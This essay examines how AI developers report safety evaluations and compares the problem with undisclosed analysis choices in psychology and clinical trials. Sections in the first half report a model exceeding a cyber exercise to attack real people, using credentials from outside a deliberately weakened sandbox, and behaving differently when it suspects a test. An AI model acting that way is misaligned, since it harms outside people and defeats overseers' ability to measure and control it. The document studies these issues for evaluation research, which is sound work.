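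Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 and its *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 both have a bug bounty heading. The Mythos 5.1 table of contents doesn't, but that doesn't prove Anthropic dropped the test. The results may have moved to the newer card's sections on external red teaming (outsiders trying to make the model misbehave) or robustness across different products. A one-line list of tests dropped, renamed or merged since the last card would save readers from guessing.

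Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 introduced an updated version of the influence campaign test. The helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 later scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (too easy to distinguish strong models from one another) and used simulated people as targets. Both are good reasons for doubt, but the second would apply equally to a reassuring score, so the classification would be more convincing if Anthropic had stated before the test how it would treat each outcome.

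Broadening a test can also make comparisons with older models unfair. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 got the best scores of any model so far on the company's automated behavioral audit, a set of thousands of simulated scenarios, and that the company has broadened its alignment testing. If the broader testing added scenarios to the audit, the ranking is fair only if Anthropic also ran the older models on them. A table listing the audit version and date for each model's run would show whether it did.

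Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI clarified which tests it had constructed after training. It also clarified how one test that tempts the model to misbehave relates to the training and to an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. These details matter because a model may do well on an alignment test after being trained on similar situations, which is weaker evidence about new situations than a good result on an unfamiliar test. OpenAI also added that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

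In its safety overview, OpenAI reports that Astra responds more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to challenging requests from real use and from people trying to provoke bad answers. This is useful evidence, but its strength depends on how OpenAI picked the requests. Suppose two models each fail 10% of requests at random, and the developer builds a test from 100 requests that the older model failed. The older model is recorded as failing all 100, while the new model will fail about 10. If the developer reran the older model, it would also fail about 10, which would show that the two are equally safe. If the older model fails the same requests every time, rerunning it won't remove the bias, and the developer needs requests chosen without looking at either model's answers.

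Anthropic's change logs mostly contain small corrections, though some concern test conditions. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on several figures. The Opus 4.8 log changes the stated token budget from 1 million to unlimited. The log in the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 narrows the wording of a commitment from "all future models" above a certain capability to "all future frontier models," to match what Anthropic had originally promised. A dated log is the right way to make such changes, but it doesn't reach people who copied the earlier text.

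### The weakened sandbox

In a July 2026 hacking exercise, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic applies to its generally available models were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations. In one case it tried to attack real people through software they might install.

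Anthropic had rated the alignment risk from Fable 5, the public version of the same model, as very low. By September it had raised its overall assessment from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

In November, Anthropic reported on a test of similar behavior in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. In a secure sandbox, an agent that would break out could get the same score as one that wouldn't, because neither has the opportunity. Anthropic therefore weakened the sandbox on purpose. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

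The setup gave the models the same opportunities, so their results can be compared. It seems clear that Mythos 5 broke out far more often than the two newer models. If the scenarios are independent, a researcher would need only about 20 scenarios per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 39% and 3.1%. Detecting a difference between 3.3% and 3.1% would take about 120,000 per model, so unless the test was enormous, Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are statistically tied.

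The setup can't be used to estimate how often Mythos 5.2 breaks out of sandboxes in actual use. Real sandboxes should have fewer vulnerabilities, which would lower the rate. But real agents do far more work than any test covers, and some of it will be in sandboxes that someone weakened by accident.

The comparison with Mythos 5 also has a weakness. Anthropic has started to model some scenarios on real incidents, and a test inspired by one model's failures will tend to show that model at its worst. Newer models may also have learned from training on similar situations. The 3.1% figure is more reassuring if they learned a general rule about staying within boundaries than if they learned to recognize this kind of scenario, which is why OpenAI's clarification about tests built after training was worth making.

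XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better when the two organizations investigated the July incident. One explanation is better training, and the other is that the newer models noticed they were in a test.

### When the model suspects a test

AISI tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A simple formula shows why this matters. Let $a$ be the share of cases in which the model suspects a test, $u_s$ its rate of unsafe behavior in those cases, and $u_n$ its rate in the others. The measured rate is then

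$$u = a\,u_s + (1-a)\,u_n$$

Suppose a test finds $u = 3.1\%$ and the model suspects a test in 96% of cases. If all the unsafe behavior happened in the other 4%, then $u_n = 3.1/4$, or about 78%. If none of it did, $u_n$ is 0. The measured rate therefore reveals almost nothing about how the model behaves when it suspects nothing. (The 3.1% and the 96% come from different tests, so this illustrates the problem and doesn't estimate the behavior of Mythos 5.2.)

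The 96% probably overstates the problem, because considering a possibility is different from believing it or acting on it. Anthropic's stricter measure uses interpretability tools, which read some of a model's internal activity, to judge whether the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) lists the shares of audit transcripts that met this standard: 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Setting $a = 43\%$ in the formula lowers the upper bound on $u_n$ to about 5.4%.

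cheema's more serious complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested changes its behavior. Anthropic ran an experiment to estimate this effect for an earlier model, Opus 4.6, and Mowshowitz quotes the result in *Claude Opus 4.6*. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful system prompts, and other tests showed limited effects. This is fairly reassuring about Opus 4.6, but a newer model that suspects tests more often could respond differently.

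Suspecting that a situation is artificial can also make a model behave worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that in simulated repetitions of the July incident, Mythos 5 often used invalid reasoning to conclude that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar results for models from other developers. A test that looks artificial could therefore overstate the danger if a model attacks only because it thinks nobody will get hurt. The paper nevertheless recommends treating such behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure. This seems right, because the model attacked real targets in the original incident.

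An unsafe result is still informative when a model suspects a test, but a safe result is weaker evidence than it used to be. Developers could publish the unsafe rate separately for cases with and without signs of suspicion, along with the number of cases in each group. If 96% of the cases in a test showed suspicion, readers could then see how small the other group was.

### Results that nobody publishes

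The clearest evidence that AI developers publish results selectively comes from a popularity ranking, not safety tests. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. It found that some developers could test several private variants and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The site's operators replied that their policy on private testing was public, and that it isn't unfair to other developers if one chooses to submit more variants.

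Testing many variants and reporting only the best result would also distort a safety score. If a developer tests 27 variants on 200 independent scenarios each, and every variant behaves unsafely 10% of the time, the safest-looking one will typically show a rate of about 6%. There is no comparable evidence that developers do this with safety tests.

Missing results are much easier to document than undisclosed benchmark changes. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026, Staufer, Feng and colleagues reviewed 30 prominent agents and found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 and no information about third-party testing for 23. Some developers may well have run tests without publishing the results. Others build on another company's model and may rely on its system card, but that card can't cover prompts and tools the developer added later.

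Even long cards leave out some test results. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz complained that Google's overview for Gemini 3 Pro often mentioned a test without giving the results, and that Anthropic's card, about 150 pages long, did the same several times. In *GPT 5.5*, he called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's. Most of the problems in this section are visible only because Anthropic described its tests in detail, so the number of known problems is a bad way to compare developers.

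### What the rules require

Three sets of rules or standards cover how developers report evaluations, and they differ in who gets to see the details.

The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it gives developers who sign it a recognized way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act against them since August 2, 2026. For the most capable models, signatories send the EU's AI Office a report that explains how they ran and scored each relevant evaluation and how the scores compare across model versions and settings. The report also includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs per evaluation. Random selection is a good safeguard because it keeps developers from picking the most favorable ones. But the public gets at most a summary of the report, and only where publication is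 necessary to assess or reduce serious risks.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Large developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, summarizing their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They can redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe the redactions and keep the full version for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It sets no detailed format for individual tests. "Catastrophic" means harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, so an agent that occasionally deletes a customer's files would be outside its scope.

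STREAM, a voluntary reporting standard from August 2025, is the most specific of the three about what readers need. McCaslin and colleagues developed it with 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. Developers who follow it explain what a test measures, how they scored it, which version of the model they used, how hard they tried to bring out its abilities, and how they interpreted the results. The original version covers only chemical and biological risks, but most of its criteria would apply equally well to tests of prompt injection or sandbox escapes.

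According to Anthropic's September card, the company's compliance framework covers both SB 53 and the EU code. A developer can satisfy both without publishing enough for readers to tell whether two scores come from the same version of a test.

### Reasons for secrecy and the role of outside evaluators

Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. A full set of questions about making a biological weapon could help someone make one, and a precise description of a monitoring system shows attackers what to avoid. Published tests tend to end up in training data, so a high score may reflect memorization. A model that has read about a safety test might also recognize it later. Contamination can also happen during a test if the model can search the web. The Mythos 5.1 card includes a blocklist for one set of exam questions in its appendix.

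These reasons apply much more to the content of tests than to the conditions. An attacker would learn almost nothing useful if developers published the number of scenarios, the version of the test, the number of attempts, how they treated failed runs, and whether older models took the same version. Publishing these details also would not help a model memorize answers.

Developers can show an outside evaluator what they don't publish. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access to Opus 5.5 through its programming interface for 10 business days and focused on whether the model could speed up AI research. METR says it did not aim to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds or assess whether the model has particular alignment properties. The Opus 5.5 card describes external testing as consistent with Anthropic's conclusion about AI research. That is a fair use of the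 work, but a reader who remembers only that METR tested the model might credit METR with a safety check it didn't do.

The arrangement also limits how independent the published text can be, because Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft summary before METR approved the final version. METR was unpaid, and it discloses all of this at the top of the page. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) published observations in November that it had made by September 23, on a snapshot that may have differed somewhat from the released model. METR's later, better-informed assessment labels this snapshot "Model 3 Early."

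An outside evaluator could use the developer's private logs to confirm how many times the developer ran each test, which results it left out, whether the tested snapshot is the released one, and whether the older models were tested on the same scenarios. This narrower check would help more with undisclosed changes than a new evaluation, take less time, and avoid exposing the tests. The evaluator would need the right to publish its findings without the developer's approval, apart from agreed redactions for security.

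## What psychology and medicine learned about undisclosed choices

Nobody knows how often undisclosed choices make an unsafe agent look safe. Psychologists and medical researchers have studied the same kind of problem in their own fields for more than a decade and found that honest researchers can produce many false results through ordinary decisions they don't report.

### Four choices and a 61% false-positive rate

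Psychology experiments usually end with a significance test. The researcher calculates a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the treatment has no effect. By convention, a result is significant if p is below 0.05. When a treatment does nothing, a single planned test should therefore produce a significant result, called a false positive, 5% of the time.

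In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated what happens when researchers can choose among several tests. They drew random data for groups of 20 imaginary participants from the same distribution, so any difference between groups was due to chance. They repeated this 15,000 times and counted how often at least one of the tests was significant.

| The researcher's freedom | False-positive rate |
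|---|---|
| Test two related outcomes and their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 participants per group if the first test isn't significant | 7.7% |
| Test with and without adjusting for gender, or look for a gender difference in the effect | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and compare any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| The first two combined | 14.4% |
| The first three combined | 30.9% |
| All four combined | 60.7% |

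The more often researchers check for significance while adding participants, the more likely they are to get a false positive. A researcher who starts with 10 people per group, runs a test after each additional person per group, and stops at significance or at 50 per group gets a false positive 22% of the time. In a survey that Simmons and colleagues cite, about 70% of behavioral scientists admitted to looking at their results before deciding whether to collect more data.

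The 61% figure applies when a treatment has no effect and a researcher uses all four freedoms. Many researchers study real effects or use fewer freedoms, so the figure is not an estimate of how many published findings are false.

Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment with an absurd result. In their first write-up, they reported that 20 students had listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental piece, and that those who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger by birth date (p = 0.040). Every statement in it was true, but it left out details that they disclosed in a fuller version. There had been 34 students and a third song, the researchers had checked the results after roughly every 10 participants, and they had collected about a dozen measures, including the age of each student's father. Without adjusting for the father's age, the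 difference was not significant (p = 0.33).

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) later recalled that many researchers, including themselves, readily admitted to dropping measures, conditions or participants to reach significance. They knew this was wrong but considered it about as serious as jaywalking. The simulations convinced Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn that it was much worse.

### When one analysis is enough

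Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, explain that the false-positive rate can exceed 5% even when a researcher runs only one test, if they would have chosen a different analysis had the data looked different. In their notation, a planned test is $T(y;\phi)$, where $y$ is the data and $\phi$ is a set of choices fixed in advance. The problem arises with $T(y;\phi(y))$, where the choices depend on the data.

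Suppose a treatment has no effect on anyone, and a researcher studies equal numbers of men and women. The researcher plots the results, sees a larger difference among the men, thinks of a sensible reason for it and tests only the men. If the difference had been larger among the women, the researcher would have found a reason to test only them. The false-positive rate is $1 - 0.95^2$, or about 9.8%, the same as if the researcher had tested both groups and reported the better result.

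Gelman and Loken regret the spread of terms like "p-hacking" and "fishing" because these terms suggest a deliberate search. Researchers who know they didn't search may wrongly conclude that the problem doesn't affect them.

Looking for bugs only when the cost seems too high has the same effect. The unsafe method from the earlier example, with a true mean cost of 30 and a limit of 25, passes 13% of the time with five seeds. If the researcher inspects the logs whenever the average is over the limit, finds something odd about the worst run and excludes it, the method passes about 33% of the time. The oddity may be real, but the researcher would not have looked for it if the average had been 22. A fairer procedure is to inspect every run for the same faults, preferably without knowing its cost.

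### How many published findings replicate?

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reports what happened when 270 researchers repeated 100 psychology studies from three leading journals. Of the original studies, 97 had significant results, and 35 of those 97 (36%) did when repeated. If all the original effects had been real and accurately measured, about 89 replications should have succeeded. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.403 to 0.197.

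Replications succeeded much more often when the original evidence was stronger. 63% were significant when the original p-value was below 0.001, compared with only 2 of 11 when it was above 0.04.

Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"*, argued that the data provide no evidence of a replication crisis. Some replications differed a lot from the originals, including one that asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon when the original had asked Israelis about military service. Using data from another project in which many laboratories repeated the same studies, they estimated that about 34 of the 100 replications would have failed by chance even if every original effect were real. They also found that 59.7% of replications succeeded when the original researchers had endorsed the plan, compared with 15.4% when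 they hadn't.

The replicators answered Gilbert and colleagues in *Response to Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"* (Anderson, Bahník and colleagues, 2016). Of the six replications that Gilbert and colleagues had listed as unfaithful, three had differences that the original researchers had recommended or accepted, and a fourth succeeded. Most of the missing endorsements were missing because the original researchers never replied, and researchers who doubted their own findings may have been less willing to endorse a replication. The estimate of 34 chance failures also included many cases where the second study found a larger effect, while 83% of the 2015 replications found a smaller one. Still, Anderson and colleagues conclude that neither optimism nor pessimism about reproducibility is warranted yet.

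Part of this dispute is about what counts as a successful replication. Gilbert and colleagues judged success by whether one study's result fell within the other's confidence interval, a measure that Lakens (2016) calls "basically impossible to interpret." The 2015 paper used five measures, which gave success rates from 36% to 68%.

Newer evidence makes it harder to blame poor replications for most of the failures. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) covers 164 papers from 54 journals. Reviewers checked each replication plan in advance, and the typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting the original effect if it was as large as reported. About 49% of the papers replicated, and the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across 13 measures, so any single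 replication rate depends heavily on which measure is chosen.

None of these projects can separate the effect of undisclosed choices from other causes. Journals prefer positive results, which exaggerates published effects even if every researcher follows a fixed plan, and some effects really differ between places and times. The simulations show that undisclosed choices could produce a pattern like this, but not how much of it they caused.

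### The same data, different answers

Other studies isolate the effect of analysis choices by giving many teams the same data. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. Twenty of the teams found a statistically significant effect. The 29 estimates ranged from 11% lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players to nearly triple the odds, with a median of 31% higher odds. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Differences in analysis quality, as rated by other analysts, didn't explain the spread.

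Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same brain scans of 108 people who had made risky decisions. Each team answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether activity in a specific brain region was related to some feature of the task. *The Failure of Blobology* lists the share of teams that answered yes to each question, which ranged from about 6% to 84%. On five questions, roughly 20% to 40% of teams said yes, so the answer a reader got would have depended heavily on which team wrote the paper.

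Agreement was higher in a study of fNIRS, another brain-imaging method, which uses light to measure blood oxygen. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* reports that at least 80% of 38 teams agreed on five of seven questions about a group of participants.

*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues, 2026) sampled 100 published studies at random within categories, which reduces the risk of organizers picking unusually ambiguous questions for these projects. At least five analysts reanalyzed each study. Of 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. For 34 of the 100 studies, every analyst agreed with the original. If disagreement were spread evenly, this would have happened for only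 about 22 studies ($0.74^5$), so some findings seem considerably more robust than others.

Experiments held up better than observational studies, perhaps because they leave fewer choices to the analyst. The sample may make findings look somewhat more reliable than they are, because Aczel and colleagues excluded studies whose original results they couldn't reproduce with the published procedure.

### Outcome switching in clinical trials

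Medical researchers are supposed to name a clinical trial's outcomes, such as the number of heart attacks within a year, before the trial starts. Outcome switching means reporting different outcomes from the ones they named. If a trial of a useless drug measures ten independent outcomes, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% threshold, and a researcher could then present that one as the purpose of the trial.

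In the COMPare project, Ben Goldacre and colleagues at Oxford compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with the protocols or registry entries written before the trials began. In 58 of them, the published paper omitted planned outcomes or added new ones without disclosure. The team wrote to the journals about all 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters. Editors at one journal objected that COMPare ignored legitimate amendments made after a trial had started. But COMPare accepted changes that were disclosed in the paper, so its main complaint was about the lack of disclosure, not the changes themselves.

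The closest equivalent in a safety benchmark is planning to report the share of episodes with any unsafe behavior, then reporting the mean cost instead because it looks better. COMPare could detect switched outcomes in medicine because researchers had left a dated record of their plans. Without such a record, an auditor of safety papers would have nothing to compare the published measures with.

### Is benchmark research similar enough?

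Vaccaro compares fields by how easily researchers can run another attempt and how many defensible choices they have. Psychology experiments offer many choices, but recruiting participants is slow and expensive. Machine learning benchmarks are easy to rerun, but fixed test sets and scoring rules limit the choices. Experiments on language-model agents are easy to rerun and offer many options, which makes them especially vulnerable to undisclosed choices. Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate, under 2,430 specifications. Depending on the specification, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse.

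Constrained reinforcement learning probably falls between ordinary benchmarks and language-model experiments. A run can take many hours of computing time, but researchers have changed the layout, cost limit and safety measure as well as the hyperparameters.

Psychology and machine learning also have similar incentives. Bell and Kampman (2021) note in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* that both fields favor positive results. A machine learning researcher who publishes only the idea that worked can also claim it was the hypothesis from the start.

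Machine learning researchers often publish their code, and a computer can repeat an experiment far more faithfully than a psychologist can. The 2015 psychology replications took 270 people about three years, and researchers still disagreed about how faithful they were. With public code, anyone can compare the settings line by line. But Bell and Kampman distinguish between reproducing a result and confirming a conclusion. If a researcher published only the safest seeds, rerunning the code with them would reproduce the same misleading average, so testing the conclusion requires new seeds.

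Shared benchmarks also fix each task and its cost function for anyone who uses the published version. This is an advantage over psychology, where researchers often design their own measures, but benchmark users still choose the tuning, the seeds and which tasks to use.

P-hacking is a concern even for the many safety claims that involve no significance test. Checking only whether the average cost is below 25 offers less protection than a test would, since a method whose true average is just over the limit passes almost half the time. To bring this down to about 5%, the researcher could require the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval to be below the limit. With a standard deviation of 10 between seeds, the average would then have to be below about 15.5 with five seeds, or 21.9 with 30. This only works if the researcher fixes the analysis in advance. Otherwise, the 5% rate can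 rise, as it did in the simulations.

Another difference makes safety tests more vulnerable than psychology experiments. A psychologist usually wants to find an effect, which is harder with a small, insensitive experiment, but a safety researcher often wants to find no harm. A small test makes that result more likely because it can miss rare failures, even without selective reporting.

### Rules for a claim about a cost limit

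In 2011, Simmons and colleagues proposed six requirements for psychology papers. Five translate naturally to claims that an agent satisfies a safety constraint.

| Psychology paper | Claim about a cost limit |
|---|---|
| Decide in advance when to stop collecting data, and report the rule | Fix the number of seeds and training steps in advance, and report both |
| List every variable collected | List every safety measure recorded |
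| Report every condition, including failed ones | Report every task, limit and variant of the method that was tested |
| If any observations were removed, also give the result with them included | Give the average cost with any excluded runs put back |
| If the analysis adjusts for another variable, also give the unadjusted result | Give the raw cost next to any discounted or normalized cost |

Simmons and colleagues came to regret the remaining requirement, at least 20 participants per group. They checked 23 later papers that cited their disclosure rules and found that only four cited all of them. The most common citation was for the sample size alone. Some researchers cited the paper to justify samples barely over 20, which Simmons and colleagues now call "comically low." Researchers could easily misuse a rule such as "use at least five seeds" in the same way.

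Simmons and colleagues also considered requiring researchers to post their data and materials, but concluded that this wouldn't solve the problem. They argued that readers shouldn't have to run their own analyses to learn that a result depends on controlling for the father's age, and that a researcher who leaves a condition out of the paper can leave it out of the data too. Likewise, readers of a benchmark result shouldn't have to search a configuration file to learn about a cost limit or an episode length.

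The replication results suggest that claims that barely pass deserve the most suspicion. An average cost of 24.6 under a limit of 25 is a bit like a p-value of 0.04. An average of 8 from the same number of seeds is much less likely to occur by chance.

However, we can't use the 61% and 36% from psychology to estimate how many safety claims are wrong. That would require a replication project for constrained reinforcement learning, which could be fairly small. Testing 20 published claims with ten new seeds each would take 200 runs. A 16-core machine could finish them in about 12 days at the 23 core-hours per run that Spoor and colleagues needed, though getting 20 different codebases to work would probably take longer.

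## Preregistration and registered reports

Machine learning researchers commonly publish their code, and many also fill in a reproducibility checklist, where they state whether the paper reports details such as hyperparameters and the number of runs. Both practices help make their choices visible, but neither records what they planned before they saw the results.

### What code and checklists leave out

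Code release has helped safe reinforcement learning a lot. Without the CAL repository, outsiders couldn't have learned that CAL's episodes last 400 steps or that its level 2 Button task has no gremlins. Checklists are weaker because authors face few consequences for ignoring them. Bell and Kampman praise the machine learning checklists but note that their requirements are never binding, whereas some psychology journals reject papers that don't meet the journal's standards. Rewards can also work. After one journal started printing a badge on papers with public data, the proportion of its papers that shared data rose from 3% to 39%.

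The bigger problem is that code and checklists describe only the final specification. If a team tried four cost measures and kept one, the repository contains only that one. To check whether the result holds under a different reasonable choice, a reviewer would have to think of the alternatives and pay to run them, and Vaccaro points out that reviewers on a deadline rarely will. It makes more sense to ask the original researchers, who already know what they tried.

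A checklist could include that question, but the researchers would answer it from memory, after using the results to decide which attempts were "real" and which were "just debugging."

### How the two procedures work

Preregistration has four steps:

1. The researchers write down their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis.
2. They upload the plan to a public registry, such as the one run by the Open Science Framework (OSF), which dates it and keeps a copy that nobody can edit.
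3. They collect the data.
4. They report every planned analysis, list any departures from the plan, and label everything else as exploratory.

Usually nobody reviews the plan. A registered report adds that review:

1. The researchers send a journal their question, hypotheses and methods before they run the experiment.
2. Reviewers judge the question and the design, and can ask for changes.
3. If they approve, the journal accepts the paper in principle.
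4. The researchers run the experiment.
5. The journal checks that they followed the plan, then publishes the paper whatever the result.

Preregistration lets readers find departures from the plan, but it doesn't stop editors from favoring positive results. Suppose 20 teams each preregister a test of a different method, and every method has a true cost of 30 against a limit of 25. With five seeds and the same spread as in the earlier examples, each method has a 13% chance of passing, so two or three will probably pass by luck. If journals publish only those, the published successes will all be wrong, even though the teams followed their preregistered plans. With registered reports, readers would also see the 17 or 18 failures.

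### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered before publication, and 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. All 25 trials published from 2000 onward had been registered before publication, and two (8%) found such a benefit.

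Kaplan and Irvin looked for other explanations. The share of trials using placebos hardly changed (60% before and 64% after), so a shift toward comparing new drugs with effective older ones is unlikely to explain the difference. Journals' preference for positive results probably doesn't explain it either, since nearly all trials of this size get published. The best evidence that registration explains it is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If those researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterward, almost half of the later trials might have counted as successes too.

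Still, other things were also changing when registration arrived around 2000. Ordinary heart care kept improving, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute became directly involved in running most of the trials. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design can't establish causation.

The timing of registration also makes the comparison between 57% and 8% a less clean before-and-after test of preregistration than it seems. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and by Kaplan and Irvin's own list, 18 of the 25 registered trials had received their first funding before then. They registered before publication, but many were probably under way by the time they did. Registering partway through a blinded trial can still prevent outcome switching, because the researchers don't yet know which outcome will look good.

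### Does preregistration reduce positive results?

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers from the same period. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

The 96% is suspicious even without a comparison. If a share $h$ of tested hypotheses is true, and a test detects a true effect with probability $w$, the expected share of positive results is

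$$h\,w + (1-h)\times 0.05$$

With $w = 0.9$, which is generous for psychology, researchers whose every hypothesis was true would get positive results 90% of the time. They could not honestly reach 96%. A rate of 44% fits researchers who are right a bit less than half the time, which seems believable. (Part of the 96% comes from the counting, since Scheel and colleagues included partly supported hypotheses.)

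Ordinary preregistration seems to affect results much less. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) matched 193 preregistered studies, excluding registered reports, with 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered. The average share of positive results was 69% in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. Effect sizes were slightly smaller in the preregistered studies, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The preregistered studies had larger samples (a median of 216 people, compared with 116), and 55% of them included a calculation of the sample size needed, compared with 23% of the others.

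One weakness of this study is that the researchers counted results differently in the two groups. For the preregistered group, they looked up the result for each hypothesis in the plan. For the other group, which had no plans, they counted nearly every statistical result in the paper. Central hypotheses probably come out positive more often than minor ones, so the two percentages may not be fully comparable.

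Van den Akker and colleagues also give a good example of how to depart from a plan. Their registered analysis included hypotheses predicting no effect. They later decided that this made the comparison unfair, so they left those hypotheses out, explained why, and printed the original analysis next to the new one. Both analyses led to the same conclusion.

Unfortunately, this finding has already been misstated. Vaccaro cites the study, along with two others, for the claim that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results, but it found no significant difference in either. The other two studies both found fewer positive results, but only one of them compared effect sizes, which were smaller.

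In *Study preregistration*, Wiseman and Watt (2026) add a case from parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic abilities. The University of Edinburgh has run a registry for such experiments since 2012. Its administrators review each confirmatory plan and ask for changes to almost all of them, and nobody can withdraw or edit a plan once testing starts. In studies from this registry, 16% of hypotheses had significant support, compared with 46.6% in unregistered studies from the same journals. They also summarize two earlier comparisons, by Schäfer and Schwarz and by Toth and colleagues, that mixed registered reports with ordinary preregistration.

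| Comparison | What the registered group did | Positive results, registered | Positive results, unregistered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiseman and Watt | Registry that reviews plans | 16% | 47% |
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered reports | 44% | 96% |
| Toth and colleagues | Mixture | 48% | 66% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Mixture | 64% | 79% |
| Van den Akker and colleagues | Preregistration, mostly without review | 69% | 68% |

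The gap is large where somebody examined the plan and absent where, for the most part, nobody did. Wiseman and Watt suggest that scrutiny is what makes the difference, along with the fact that a researcher can quietly abandon a plan on an ordinary registry more easily than a paper a journal has accepted. I.e., a date stamp alone may not change much. (Watt helped to found the Edinburgh registry, so she has some stake in that conclusion, but the table points the same way without her study.)

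If psychic abilities don't exist, about 5% of these hypotheses should have had significant support, not 16%. The excess might come from missing results, since researchers had posted none for eight of the 53 registered confirmatory studies and had discontinued five. It might also come from flawed experiments, such as ones where participants could pick up ordinary cues. Preregistration doesn't correct such flaws. Similarly, a team could preregister a test in the fixed CAL arena, follow the plan perfectly, and still not know whether the agent had memorized its route.

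### Why the comparisons don't show cause

None of these studies randomly assigned researchers to preregister or not. Those who preregister may already be more careful, more junior, or more worried about their reputations. Researchers may also choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt, because the format guarantees publication even if the result is negative. That would lower the share of positive results without any change in how honestly researchers test their hypotheses.

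A lower share of positive results is also only a proxy for whether the results are true, since a field could get its positive rate down to 44% by testing worse ideas. The medical evidence that Wiseman and Watt review is mixed too. One comparison found no difference between registered and unregistered trials, while two others found larger effects in the unregistered ones.

I think the case for registered reports is fairly strong, mainly because the 96% in ordinary papers is so hard to explain without selection. The case that unreviewed preregistration changes results is weak. Unreviewed preregistration is mainly useful because it lets readers count departures from a plan.

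### Plans that researchers didn't follow

When people check preregistrations, they find many problems. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) examined every article published in *Psychological Science* with a preregistration badge between February 2015 and November 2017. They had to set aside 11 of the articles' 38 plans, four because they couldn't tell which document was the final plan and seven because the plan lacked basic details, most often the statistical analysis.

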